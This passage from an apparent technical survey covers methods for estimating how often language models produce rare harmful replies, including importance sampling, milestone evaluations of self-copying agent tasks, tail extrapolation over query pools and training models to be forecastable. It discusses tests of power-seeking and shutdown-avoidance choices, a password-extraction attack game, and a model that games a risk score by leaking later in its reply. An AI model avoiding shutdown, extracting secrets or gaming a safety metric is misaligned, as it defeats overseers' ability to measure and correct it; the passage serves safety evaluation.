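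The commenter suggested capping the factor by which the mixture can raise any token's probability over the original model's. If the cap is 2 and the mixture writes only ten tokens, with the original model writing the rest, no behaviour can become more than 1,024 times as common. If a behaviour then appears in 10% of replies, $p$ must be at least about $10^{-4}$. The cap gives no upper limit on $p$, so it can't show that a model is safe. Over 100 tokens, the same cap allows a factor of $2^{100}$, which makes the lower limit useless. The developers replied that the idea was closer to designing a proposal distribution for importance sampling than to extrapolation.

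### Checking rarer events

To check rarer events, researchers have used smaller models or simpler behaviours. Dorman and colleagues study a story-writing model with 8 million parameters, far fewer than any chat model has. They estimate how often its 100-token continuation of a story opening is unusually hard to read, according to a formula based on word and sentence length. They do the same for continuations to which the model assigns extreme probabilities.

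Dorman and colleagues' sampler starts with a complete story, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It then keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours extreme scores. The sampler strengthens this preference in ten steps, and a statistical method combines the stories from all the steps with 200,000 ordinary ones to recover the original probabilities. The reference is a run of about 4.2 million ordinary stories, in which a single story corresponds to a probability of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. For smaller probabilities, they can only compare the sampler's results with each other. Doubling the length of its runs changed some of the tail estimates by nearly their full size, and they think those estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

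Yang and colleagues tried this sampler on events with known probabilities. It was accurate for moderately common events, but it never found events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. They suggest that local rewrites have trouble reaching isolated ways for an event to happen.

Their own references go down to $10^{-9}$, because they chose events whose probability they can calculate without waiting for a hit. The main event is that a particular token $v$ appears somewhere in a reply of $L$ tokens. If $y_{<i}$ is the reply before position $i$, then

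$$p = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} \Pr(v \mid y_{<i})\,\mathbf{1}\{v \notin y_{<i}\}\right].$$

The sum adds the probabilities that $v$ first appears at each position. Every sampled reply contributes a positive amount for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that never appear in it. For the rarest events reported, the relative error is 0.74% on GPT-2 Small and 1.32% on the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Counting would take around $10^{13}$ replies to reach a 1% relative error at $p = 10^{-9}$.

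The estimator under test adjusts a copy of the model's weights until the token becomes common, then reweights the samples. On GPT-2 events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, 128 replies after training were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15. For events between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the average saving in computation over naive sampling was more than 800-fold, including training. When the event required three tokens in any order, the largest saving was only 11-fold. Neither the saving nor the reference method carries over directly to harmful replies, because they can take far more forms and a grader's verdict can't be calculated from the next-token probabilities.

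| Study or method | Event | Model | Rarest probability checked | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful reply to one request | Five chat models | $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 replies per request | Most estimates close to the reference, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Logit path extrapolation | Compliance with one request | Qwen 3 4B | $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 replies per request | Same ranking accuracy with up to 30 times fewer replies |
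| Dorman and colleagues | Story with an extreme score | 8-million-parameter story model | About $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 4.2 million stories | Narrower intervals than direct sampling in the tails |
| Yang and colleagues | Particular token in a reply | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | $10^{-9}$ | Calculated from next-token probabilities | 95% of estimates typically within a factor of about 15 (GPT-2, 128 replies) |

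### Grading errors that cancel

When the same grader labels the replies in both runs, its mistakes can disappear from the comparison. Suppose it flags a fraction $f$ of harmless replies and misses a fraction $m$ of harmful ones. The rate it reports is

$$q = (1-m)\,p + f(1-p),$$

and both the reference and the estimator are measuring $q$. With $p = 10^{-5}$, $f = 10^{-4}$ and no misses, both should come out near $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. They agree perfectly, and both are 11 times too high. If the grader instead misses half the harmful replies and never raises a false alarm, both are half the true value.

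Large reference runs need a very accurate grader. In the Qwen test, one false alarm among a request's 100,000 replies is enough to count the model as having complied with that request. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 100,000 on average will misclassify 63% of the requests that the model always refuses. Keeping that share below 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about one in two million.

The errors don't always cancel. Suppose the false alarms come from oddly worded refusals. A proposal that rarely refuses will produce few of them, so importance sampling may return $10^{-5}$ while the reference gives $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. The estimator then looks 11 times too low even though it is right. Someone should read the flagged replies from both runs before concluding that the estimator is wrong.

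Reading the flagged replies takes little time, since a reference of 10,000 replies at a rate of $10^{-3}$ contains only about ten. In the story-writing experiment, reading the "difficult" texts showed that many were a single syllable repeated dozens of times, which the readability formula counts as very long words. Finding harmful replies that the grader missed takes much more work. If the grader misses harmful replies that occur once in 10,000, a person would have to read about 10,000 unflagged replies to find one. A team can test the grader on harmful replies from the proposal, which are plentiful, although the original model might word its own differently.

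If the grader turns out to be wrong, the team can regrade an ordinary reference run without sampling again. Liu and colleagues point out that this also holds for their splitting-like method, because all its replies come from the original model. But a proposal distribution built around the old definition of the behaviour may hardly ever produce the replies that a new definition adds.

### Why long outputs are hard to reweight

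Yang and colleagues split the error of importance sampling into two parts, one of which tends to grow as the ratios for successive tokens multiply. Let $r$ be the fraction of the proposal's replies that show the behaviour, and let $D$ be the variance of the weights among those replies, divided by the square of their mean. With $N$ replies, the squared relative error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right).$$

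Making the proposal less safe raises $r$, which shrinks the first term, but it usually also raises $D$. To see how fast $D$ can grow, suppose each token's log ratio is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. After $T$ tokens, $D = e^{Ts^2} - 1$. The table assumes that half of the proposal's replies show the behaviour.

| Tokens where the models differ | Typical mismatch per token | $D$ | Replies needed for 10% relative error |
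|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% ($s = 0.3$) | 1.5 | 390 |
| 200 | 11% ($s = 0.1$) | 6.4 | 1,400 |
| 200 | 22% ($s = 0.2$) | 3,000 | 600,000 |
| 200 | 35% ($s = 0.3$) | 66 million | 13 billion |
| 1,000 | 11% ($s = 0.1$) | 22,000 | 4.4 million |

Naive sampling needs a million replies for the same precision at $p = 10^{-4}$, so two of these proposals are worse than using none. They would also tend to underestimate $p$. In the 13-billion case, the median weight is about 1/8,100 of the mean, so a run of a few hundred replies will usually give an estimate that is far too low.

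The top row shows why Angell and colleagues hand over to the original model early. Every ratio after that is 1. Blending also limits the weights. If the original model has a half share in every blended token, no ratio can exceed 2, so ten such tokens can't produce a weight above 1,024. Handing over early should work well when the opening words largely determine whether the model will comply, but it would do little for a failure that begins late in a long reply.

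### Agents completing tasks

An agent might write 25,000 tokens in one attempt at a task. Even a typical mismatch of 11% per token would make $D$ about $e^{250}$. Evaluators have instead tried dividing the task into parts that the agent completes often enough for them to count the successes.

The milestone method starts the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each stage, measures the success rate for that stage, and multiplies the rates together. Phuong and colleagues (2024) used it on tasks an AI system would need to master to acquire resources and copy itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines one of their results, on the task "Implement paper". Two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the reported upper limit on the probability of success was below one in 2,700. Forty failures at the whole task, analysed with the same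 kind of prior, would give a limit of only about one in 12. Nearly all the difference comes from assuming that an agent must pass every milestone to succeed, and that it would pass each one at the rate measured from the prepared state.

Højmark and colleagues (2024) compared estimates from the milestone method and a method based on expert help with measured solve rates, and found that both gave underestimates. One reason the milestone method does so is that an agent can finish a task by a route the evaluator didn't plan. For example, if an agent passes each of two milestones 20% of the time, the method gives 4%, but if another 6% of its attempts succeed in some other way, the true rate is 10%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes another source of error, which is that the prepared states may differ from those the agent reaches by itself. An agent may do worse when continuing someone else's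 half-finished work than its own, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high if the prepared state is tidier than anything the agent would have produced.

In the other method, known as expert best-of-$N$, the agent proposes $N$ possible actions at a difficult step and a human expert picks one. The evaluator then has to discount the result for the help. A discount of $1/N$ for each choice seems natural, but it is too harsh. Write $\pi(a)$ for the chance that the agent proposes action $a$ in one try, and $g(a)$ for the chance that the expert ends up picking it. The expert can pick $a$ only if it is among the $N$ proposals, so $g(a) \le N\pi(a)$, and the correct importance weight satisfies

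$$\frac{\pi(a)}{g(a)} \ge \frac{1}{N}.$$

Suppose a task has five steps and half of the agent's proposals at each step would work. Alone, the agent succeeds with probability $(1/2)^5$, or about 3.1%. An expert choosing from four proposals finds a good one 94% of the time at each step. Multiplying this rate by 1/4 at each step to estimate how often the agent would succeed alone gives 0.07% for the whole task, which is 44 times too low. If only one proposal in 100 would work, multiplying by 1/4 is nearly right, because the expert will almost never see two good proposals. The method is therefore least accurate at the steps where the agent is most likely to succeed alone.

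Later work hasn't provided the missing comparison for rare agent failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reuses the older record and describes its calculation as a heuristic, not a proof. Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to multi-turn conversations, which would need a simulated user and multiply the ratios across turns. Yang and colleagues are motivated by agents but test on whether certain tokens appear.

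A reference run for an agent is possible when the behaviour is moderately rare. If each attempt takes ten minutes, 10,000 attempts take about 69 days on one machine or 17 hours on a hundred. For one task, that would measure a success rate of $10^{-3}$ to within about 32%.

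## Fitting on few queries and testing on many more

The reference runs above check estimates for one request or one task. Tail extrapolation instead forecasts the elicitation probability of the worst query among the millions that users send. A team can test such a forecast by holding out scale:

1. Collect a large pool of queries and pick a small fit set from it at random.
2. Measure the elicitation probability of each query in the fit set, and forecast the highest value in a test set 10 to 1,000 times larger.
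3. Measure the rest of the pool and compare its highest value with the forecast.

Jones and colleagues, who developed the method mostly at Anthropic, also ran the fullest published test of this kind.

### Measuring elicitation probabilities

They measured elicitation probabilities in three ways. The first is to write one harmful sentence in advance and compute the probability that the model replies with exactly that sentence. This takes the least computation, a single forward pass, but it misses every other wording of the same information. The second is to compute the probability of only the sentence's key word, given that the model has already written the words before it. These probabilities are higher, but an attacker could exploit them only by writing the start of the model's reply. The third is to sample many replies and count those that contain the key word anywhere. This comes closest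 to measuring the real risk, but it takes far more computation, since 100 replies to each of 100,000 queries is 10 million replies. Most of the tests therefore use the first two. An estimator for single prompts, such as the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues, could reduce the computation the third requires.

### Why the worst queries might follow a line

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p_i$ into a score,

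$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i),$$

using natural logarithms. Probabilities stop at 1, so a straight line fitted to them would eventually run past any possible value. The score has no upper limit, and any forecast on the score scale converts back to a valid probability. The scale is very uneven, though. Going from $p_i = 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ raises the score by 0.69, while going from 0.1 to 0.9 raises it by 3.08. An error of 0.1 in the score is a factor of about four at $p_i = 10^{-6}$ and hardly matters near 1.

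The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. If the suitably rescaled maximum settles into any fixed shape as $n$ grows, that shape is one of three, and the Gumbel distribution is one of them. A Gumbel variable exceeds $x$ with probability

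$$S(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right),$$

where $\mu$ sets its location and $\beta$ its spread. For large $x$ the inner exponential is tiny, and $1 - e^{-\epsilon} \approx \epsilon$, so

$$\log S(x) \approx -\frac{x - \mu}{\beta}.$$

The upper tail of the original scores has the same approximately linear form. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is the one where $S = 1/n$, which gives

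$$\psi(n) \approx \mu + \beta \log n.$$

Each tenfold increase in queries then adds the same amount, $2.30\beta$, to the worst score.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three shapes applies, or how far into the tail the line begins. Jones and colleagues support their choice of Gumbel with an analogy to the scaling laws of language model training, where the logarithm of the model's loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computation rises. Taking the worst of $n$ queries is a crude kind of optimisation, so they expect it to follow a similar line. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but the evidence for it has to come from the held-out test.

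To fit the line to the ten worst queries, they first estimate the probability of exceeding the $i$-th highest of the $m$ scores as about $i/(m+1)$. They then regress the logarithm of this probability on the score, using ordinary least squares.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a team measures 1,000 queries, and the ten highest elicitation probabilities are 2.0%, 0.95%, 0.80%, 0.50%, 0.44%, 0.36%, 0.34%, 0.27%, 0.25% and 0.24%. Their scores run from $-1.36$ down to $-1.80$. The regression gives $\log S = -5.29\psi - 14.21$, and setting $S = 1/n$ gives

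$$\psi(n) = \frac{\log n - 14.21}{5.29}.$$

| Queries | Forecast score | Forecast highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $-1.38$ | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | $-0.95$ | 7.6% |
| 100,000 | $-0.51$ | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | $-0.08$ | 34% |

The team then measures another 100,000 queries. If the worst of them has an elicitation probability of 40%, the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.1, or about 0.3 in $\log_{10}$ units.

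The line can also be read in reverse to forecast how often a query will exceed a given elicitation probability. Here, the forecast is that one query in 10 million will exceed 50%.

A single query can change these forecasts a lot. If the top query in the fit set had come out at 1% instead of 2%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 11% instead of 19%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

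The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries meant to draw out one piece of harmful information, then removed any that already contained the answer. They measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models would produce one specific harmful sentence. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the fit set and calculated its expected maximum. The table gives the average absolute error in forecasts for the worst query, in $\log_{10}$ units.

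| Fit queries | Line, 10,000 test queries | Line, 50,000 | Line, 90,000 | Baseline, 10,000 | Baseline, 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 | 2.10 | 2.77 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.16 | 2.10 | 2.72 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.43 | 2.10 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 | 2.03 | 2.51 |

The line's average error over all sizes is 1.7 (a factor of about 47), compared with 2.4 for the baseline. The abstract's claim of success "across up to three orders of magnitude" of query volume depends on the top row, where the line is typically off by a factor of 100 or more on most test sizes.

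The average also combines good forecasts with very bad ones. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% were off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Anthropic's summary, also by Jones and colleagues, gives a better figure of 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But errors at 90,000 are oddly low throughout the table, even when only 100 queries were used for fitting. After the filtering, some substances may have had too few queries left to fill the largest test sets, which would change the mix of substances in that column.

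The line underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The line forecasts the level that one query in $n$ reaches. All $n$ queries stay below that level with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 37%, so even a perfect forecast would underestimate the worst query about 63% of the time. That is the right benchmark for the line, rather than the 50% that Jones and colleagues give for an unbiased method. At 34%, the line clearly leans towards overestimates, which is the safer direction.

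They also forecast how often the probability of the key word would exceed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, in cases where fewer than one fit query in $m$ had exceeded them. The line's forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the baseline's by a factor of about 4,500. Averaging the forecasts from many random fit sets cut the line's error to a factor of 2.4 but barely helped the baseline. Much of the line's error therefore comes from which queries happen to land in the fit set, and a developer with only one small fit set can't average that error away.

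The line's estimates of the chance of at least one harmful reply, with one reply per query, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues built test sets of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000, so even the largest set contained nothing rarer than about one query in 100,000.

Two other tests look much better. With sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for a baseline that repeats the highest value in the fit set. The test of misaligned actions used about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average log error was 0.06 for the line and 0.12 for the baseline.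 In both tests the highest probabilities were often large, which keeps log errors small. For example, a forecast of 0.6 for a true value of 0.9 has a log error of only 0.18. On questions where no system prompt in the fit set had pushed the probability above 0.5, which are the cases that need a forecast, the line's error rose to 0.19 and the baseline's to 0.28.

### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast's error mathematically. On the score scale, for a large enough fit set,

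$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual maximum} \approx T + C - G.$$

$T$ is noise from having only a few points, $C$ comes from curvature in the tail, and $G$ is the gap left by a rare kind of query that the fit set missed.

Even on a perfectly straight tail, a line fitted to ten points is too steep on average, partly because the highest scores in a sample tend to lie further into the tail than their assigned positions. If the true slope is $\beta$, the line overestimates the score by an average of $0.79\beta$ when the test set is 10 times the size of the fit set, $1.53\beta$ at 100 times and $2.26\beta$ at 1,000 times. Since the true score rises by $2.30\beta$ per factor of ten, the fitted line is about 32% too steep. In the invented example, removing this bias would lower the forecast for 100,000 queries from 19% to about 13%. The bias is consistent with what Jones and colleagues found when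 they used forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks. Their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so when they extrapolated further. Other formulas for the positions of the ten points can remove the bias but not the scatter.

With ten points, even an efficient estimate of the slope has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the example, an error of that size in either direction would change the estimated frequency of queries above 50% from one in 10 million to one in 700,000 or one in two billion. Fitting more points reduces the noise but brings in common queries that may lie outside the straight part of the tail. The published errors suggest that including such queries was the main limit on accuracy in the misuse test. When forecasting to a hundred times as many queries as were fitted, the average error was 2.15 with 100 fit queries and 1.71 with 500.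 With 1,000 fit queries, forecasting further hardly changed the error.

Curvature makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than the fitted line implies, because scores then rise more and more slowly, and too low if the tail is heavier. The ten highest-scoring of 1,000 queries cover only probabilities from about one in 100 to one in 1,000, so they provide little evidence about a bend at lower probabilities.

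Related work on repeated attempts gives a reason to expect bends in the fitted line. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that make many attempts at each task in a collection. For any single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, yet success across the collection follows a power law, a straight line on log-log axes, because there is a heavy tail of tasks with tiny success probabilities. The line therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and in a finite collection it has to end once there are enough attempts to solve even the hardest task. A slope fitted to queries could similarly change when a different kind of query becomes the most dangerous.

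### The rare kind of query that the fit set misses

The third error is the most dangerous because it makes the forecast too low without any visible sign. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of queries belong to a high-risk kind, the chance that $m$ fit queries contain none and $n$ later queries contain at least one is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1 - (1-\epsilon)^n\right].$$

Suppose that in the invented example one query in 20,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. With 1,000 fit queries and 100,000 later ones, there is a 94% chance that the trick is missing from the fit queries but appears in the later ones. The fitted line would still look good, but it would put the worst query at 19% instead of 90% and underestimate the frequency of queries above 50% by a factor of about 500.

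Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates on real prompts too. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast from a line fitted to 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050.

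The errors of Jones and colleagues went in the opposite direction. The source of the queries is probably part of the reason, though the models and behaviours also differ. A model that writes 100,000 queries for one substance from a single set of instructions will probably produce many variations on a few themes, and their tail may well be smooth. Real users bring unrelated purposes and tricks. Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt, but a real attacker who finds a wording that nearly works will try similar ones.

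Estimates can become much less accurate when the mix of queries differs between the fit and test sets. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, splitting the queries randomly gave a mean squared error of 3.08 in $\log_{10}$ units, or a typical error of a factor of about 57. When they took the fit set only from the mildest family of attacks and the test set from the others, the mean squared error rose to 13.83, or a factor of about 5,000. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart at a large enough scale. Showing that test queries resemble real ones on average therefore doesn't show that they represent them in the tail.

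Splitting one pool at random can't expose this problem. If a kind of failure occurs in one query in a million, a pool of 100,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it, and then no split of that pool will contain one either. A billion real queries would contain about a thousand.

Random splits can also make the test too easy. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests with 25 rewordings each, and used a random 30% of the 7,725 queries to forecast the worst case in the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable, but the test set was only 2.3 times the size of the fit set. The chance that a request had no rewording in the fit set was 0.013%, so almost every request appeared in both sets. The experiment therefore tested the forecasts mainly on new wordings of requests already in the fit set. To test them on new requests, all rewordings of each request would have to be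 kept in the same set.

### Training a model to be forecastable

If common queries carry no information about a rare kind, no forecaster that sees only common queries can do well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. At each training step they split a large set of inputs at random into a small fit set and a large test set, fit the line to the first, and measure its errors on the highest scores in the second. The training loss is

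$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j \in J} w_j\left(\hat{\psi}_j - \psi_j\right)^2,$$

where $\psi_j$ is the $j$-th highest score in the test set, $\hat{\psi}_j$ is the line's forecast for it, and $J$ covers the scores that lie beyond the range of the fit set. The weights $w_j$ make each factor of ten in deployment size count equally. Another term in the training keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was.

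A model can lower this loss by becoming more dangerous, because raising the risk of ordinary inputs also raises the line. In a run with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared error on new cases fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the worst probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any part of the training signal that would raise an input's risk.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on a password game. A small chat model, Qwen3-0.6B, is given a system prompt containing a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it, and each user prompt is an attempt to extract the password. The risk is the probability that the model's next token is the password. About 0.3% of the prompts are much stronger attacks built by an optimiser, so a fit set of 44 prompts usually contains none and a test set of 891 usually contains at least one. On passwords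 that the model hadn't seen in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower the risk, or correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model, cut the error by less than a factor of 6.

The gain has limited practical value. Training also lowered the worst leak probability from roughly 0.1 by about 40 orders of magnitude, and at that level no decision depends on whether the forecast is right. Training directly against the risk lowered the probability about as much.

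The other main test uses an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. The risk is the agent's regret, meaning how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. With 96 layouts in the fit set and 1,920 in the test set, the method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training for higher reward. After a simple correction fitted to the training forecasts, the factors were 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training. The agent trained for forecastability also did better at the task, with its worst regret falling by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training.

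A version of the method that tries to change the model as little as possible is a better guide to whether forecastability is useful by itself. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training against the forecast weakens it as a check. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, which a score based on the first token doesn't measure. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token, and the trained model never leaked it. They also found that five forecasting methods not used in training became far more accurate. But their first attempts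 on the WildChat prompts produced models whose replies had collapsed, so a broken model can still have a good risk score.

These audits show that the password model didn't cheat in the ways they tested. They used the same kinds of prompt as training, so they can't show what would happen with a kind of attack that was missing from it. An accurate forecast is also less surprising after such training than it would be for an ordinary model, so it is weaker evidence about the unseen part of the tail. A developer that trains this way should have a separate team test the forecast with a different measure of harm and with kinds of attack not used in training. This training also needs scores for large sets of inputs, so it will save the most computation when a team has to make many later forecasts from small fit sets.

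### Designing a sound test

Real deployments lie well beyond the tested range. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six factors of ten, compared with two for 1,000 to 100,000. A tail that is straight over the first two can still bend over the next four, although Jones and colleagues say that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot.

A test should therefore fit the line to query sets of several sizes. Forecasts from 100 queries to 10,000 and from 1,000 to 100,000 both extrapolate a hundredfold, but they test different depths of the tail. If the larger fit set doesn't give more accurate forecasts, or the errors become biased in a new direction, the tail probably isn't straight. The team should fix the number of fitted points and the definition of harm before looking at any test set.

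The team should plot each forecast's signed error against the ratio of test queries to fit queries, because an average absolute error would hide both a few disastrous forecasts and a consistent bias in one direction. The plot should also include the trivial forecast that repeats the highest value in the fit set. The largest ratios get the weakest testing, since a pool of 100,000 queries yields nine separate pairs of 1,000 fit and 10,000 test queries but only one pair of 1,000 and 90,000. To test what happens when the fit set misses a kind of query, the team can leave one family of attacks out of the fit set, put it in the test set, and repeat this for each family. This measures how much an unknown family might throw off the forecast, though an unknown family could be worse than any known one.

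The result should state how far the method can extrapolate, measured as the ratio of queries forecast to queries fitted. A team might require 90% of forecasts to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, and report the largest ratio at which its tests support that claim. If every forecast falls within that range, 29 independent forecasts at that ratio are enough to support the claim with 95% confidence. The team can then refit the line to all its queries and forecast only up to that ratio, assuming the tail keeps its shape.

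With a pool of 100,000 queries and a maximum ratio of 100, the limit is 10 million queries. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day would pass it in about six minutes if the pool represented all traffic. If the pool represents one narrow kind of request that makes up one message in 10,000, the forecast covers about 40 days. After that, the team would need a larger pool or a count from real use.

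## Judging an estimate that no reference run can reach

Some estimated probabilities are too small for a team to check by counting. If an estimator returns $\hat{p} = 10^{-12}$ and is about right, a reference estimate based on ten hits would take about ten trillion runs, over 2,000 times as many as Wu and Hilton used for each of their input distributions. The team has to judge the estimate by how the estimator behaves, any theorems that apply to it, and its record on more common events.

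### Checks that need no reference

The simplest check is to run the estimator again with different random numbers. If five runs return between $0.8 \times 10^{-12}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{-12}$, sampling noise is small. But every run shares the method's assumptions and its bugs. Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in QLD, the method that recombines parts of recorded activations. A mistake in a numerical tolerance made the code treat some valid points as invalid, and every repeat run would have contained the same mistake.

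For importance sampling, a team can also calculate the effective sample size from the weights $w_i$ of the $n$ hits:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Equal weights give $n_{\text{eff}} = n$. If one hit out of 1,000 carries half the total weight, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 4, and the estimate deserves little trust. A high value is much less informative, because the formula includes only the failures that the proposal produced. If the model has another, more likely way of failing that the proposal never produces, $n_{\text{eff}}$ can be close to $n$ while $\hat{p}$ is far too low.

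Random-walk methods, such as MHIS and GA-AMLS, have their own checks. A walk that rejects nearly every move is stuck, and one that accepts nearly every move is probably taking tiny steps. The autocorrelation time measures roughly how many steps the walk needs to produce an independent sample. Starting several walks in different places can also reveal regions that a single walk would miss, but only if at least one of the walks reaches them.

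If the estimator relies on a fitted distribution, the team can substitute another that fits the recorded data about as well and see whether the estimate changes. It can also compare the estimate with one from a different method. If one method gives $10^{-9}$ and another $10^{-12}$, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of about 32 or more.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) report in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that seemingly very different algorithms can return nearly the same value with high confidence and still be very far from the truth. They studied a statistical problem with the same difficulty, estimating the total probability that a model with many hidden variables gives to its data. With language models, ITGIS and MHIS both follow gradients of the target's score, so both would probably miss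 a planted trigger that has no gradient on ordinary inputs.

| Check | Error it can reveal | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Sampling noise | Biases and bugs common to every run |
| Effective sample size | A few samples dominating the estimate | Failures the proposal never produces |
| Mixing of the walk | A walk that is stuck or too slow | Regions no walk has reached, or a wrong distribution |
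| Changing the fitted distribution | Dependence on an assumed tail | Flaws common to every distribution tried |
| Comparing unlike methods | Errors in only one method | Errors the methods share |

### Stable answers that are wrong

GA-AMLS, the multilevel splitting method that works on activations, passes most of these checks even when its estimates are badly wrong. Parulekar and Liu ran it and QLD five times on each of 264 targets, including 24 they chose because GA-AMLS had greatly underestimated them. Within each combination of model and input distribution, the median standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 in $\log_{10}$ units, a factor of about 1.26. The standard deviation of GA-AMLS's errors across targets was 0.7 to 3.1, or factors of 5 to about 1,300. Variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the log errors, so averaging any number of runs would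 have removed almost none of the error.

The random walks also seemed to work well. Even in runs whose final estimates were far too low, they accepted close to 57% of their moves, the theoretically recommended rate for this kind of walk. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined for autocorrelation, the walk took 900 steps at every stage and needed only about 9 to 13 to produce a fresh sample. It was apparently sampling the fitted distribution well, which suggests that the distribution itself was wrong.

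To test this, they changed the tail of the fitted distribution. GA-AMLS normally uses a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. They tried four tails on 12 targets from the two-layer model with hexadecimal inputs, the hardest of the eight distributions for GA-AMLS, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low.

| Assumed tail | Chance that one coordinate exceeds 6 | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
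|---|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | $5 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, 5 (the default) | $9 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, 10 | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 6 of 12 |
| Gaussian | $10^{-9}$ | 11 of 12 |

The share of severe underestimates rose from 0% to 92%. With 12 targets and one run each, the 95% interval for the 92% figure is wide, about 62% to 99.8%, but it lies well above any rate compatible with the 0% result. The data can't distinguish 0 of 12 from 1 of 12, including in another test where the count fell from one to zero when the coordinates shared a common tail instead of varying independently. On two easier distributions, Python code and English words, changing the tail made little difference. The experiment counted only underestimates, so it doesn't show whether the heaviest tail made other estimates too high.

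A team without reference runs could still use this test to find that its estimate depends on the assumed tail, but it couldn't tell which tail is right. The recorded activations show how each coordinate behaves only out to about one input in 65,000. A rare output can depend on how 512 coordinates combine much further out, where there are no recordings. The team should then report the full range of estimates from tails that fit the recordings about equally well.

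QLD has a similar problem. The plateau that Wu and Hilton found is a sign of bias, since extra samples remove only noise. But they could see it only because they had reference probabilities. Without those probabilities, QLD's estimates would have settled on a value and the method would have appeared to work. A large budget is more useful for comparing two methods, because if they still disagree once both have settled, at least one is biased.

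### Why an unbiased estimate gives only a lower limit

An estimator that is unbiased and never negative comes with a guarantee, but only in one direction. Let $c$ be any number above 1. The average of $\hat{p}$ over all possible runs is $p$. Runs with $\hat{p} \ge cp$ contribute at least $cp$ times their probability to that average, and the other runs can't contribute less than zero. So

$$p = \mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] \ge cp \cdot \Pr(\hat{p} \ge cp),$$

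and dividing by $cp$ gives Markov's inequality,

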